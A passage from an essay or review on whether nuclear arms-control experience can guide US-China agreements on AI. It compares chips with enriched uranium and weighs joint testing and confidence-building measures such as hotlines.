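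Fujimoto and Benz also rely on the nuclear record, because it is the longest example of hostile superpowers building checks that both could accept. But they cite three differences between nuclear weapons and AI that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the bomb. AI is digital and does not need the same heavy industry. It also changes so quickly that negotiators may not finish before the technology is different.

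The nuclear comparison holds up better for chips than for models. Like enriched uranium, chips are scarce, hard to make and impossible to send electronically. But for decades the IAEA has used the same figure for roughly how much uranium-235, in highly enriched form, a country could make a bomb from, which is 25 kilograms. If that amount had shrunk sixfold each year, it would have fallen below 120 grams after three years, and inspectors could not have kept up.

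Daley objects that some nuclear treaties rested on both sides accepting that neither could win, whereas a government that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly has little reason to warn its rival or slow down. He borrows nuclear verification methods without assuming that the same bargain exists. Whether it exists depends on what leaders believe about the AI race, and the next model could change those beliefs.

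Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments agreed a comprehensive test ban in 1996. Daley wants similar joint tests for AI, in much shorter cycles, to begin before either side commits to a treaty position. Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which share information without limiting anything. The United States and China took such a step in September 2026, when they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, a comparable measure, opened in 1963, nine years before SALT I.
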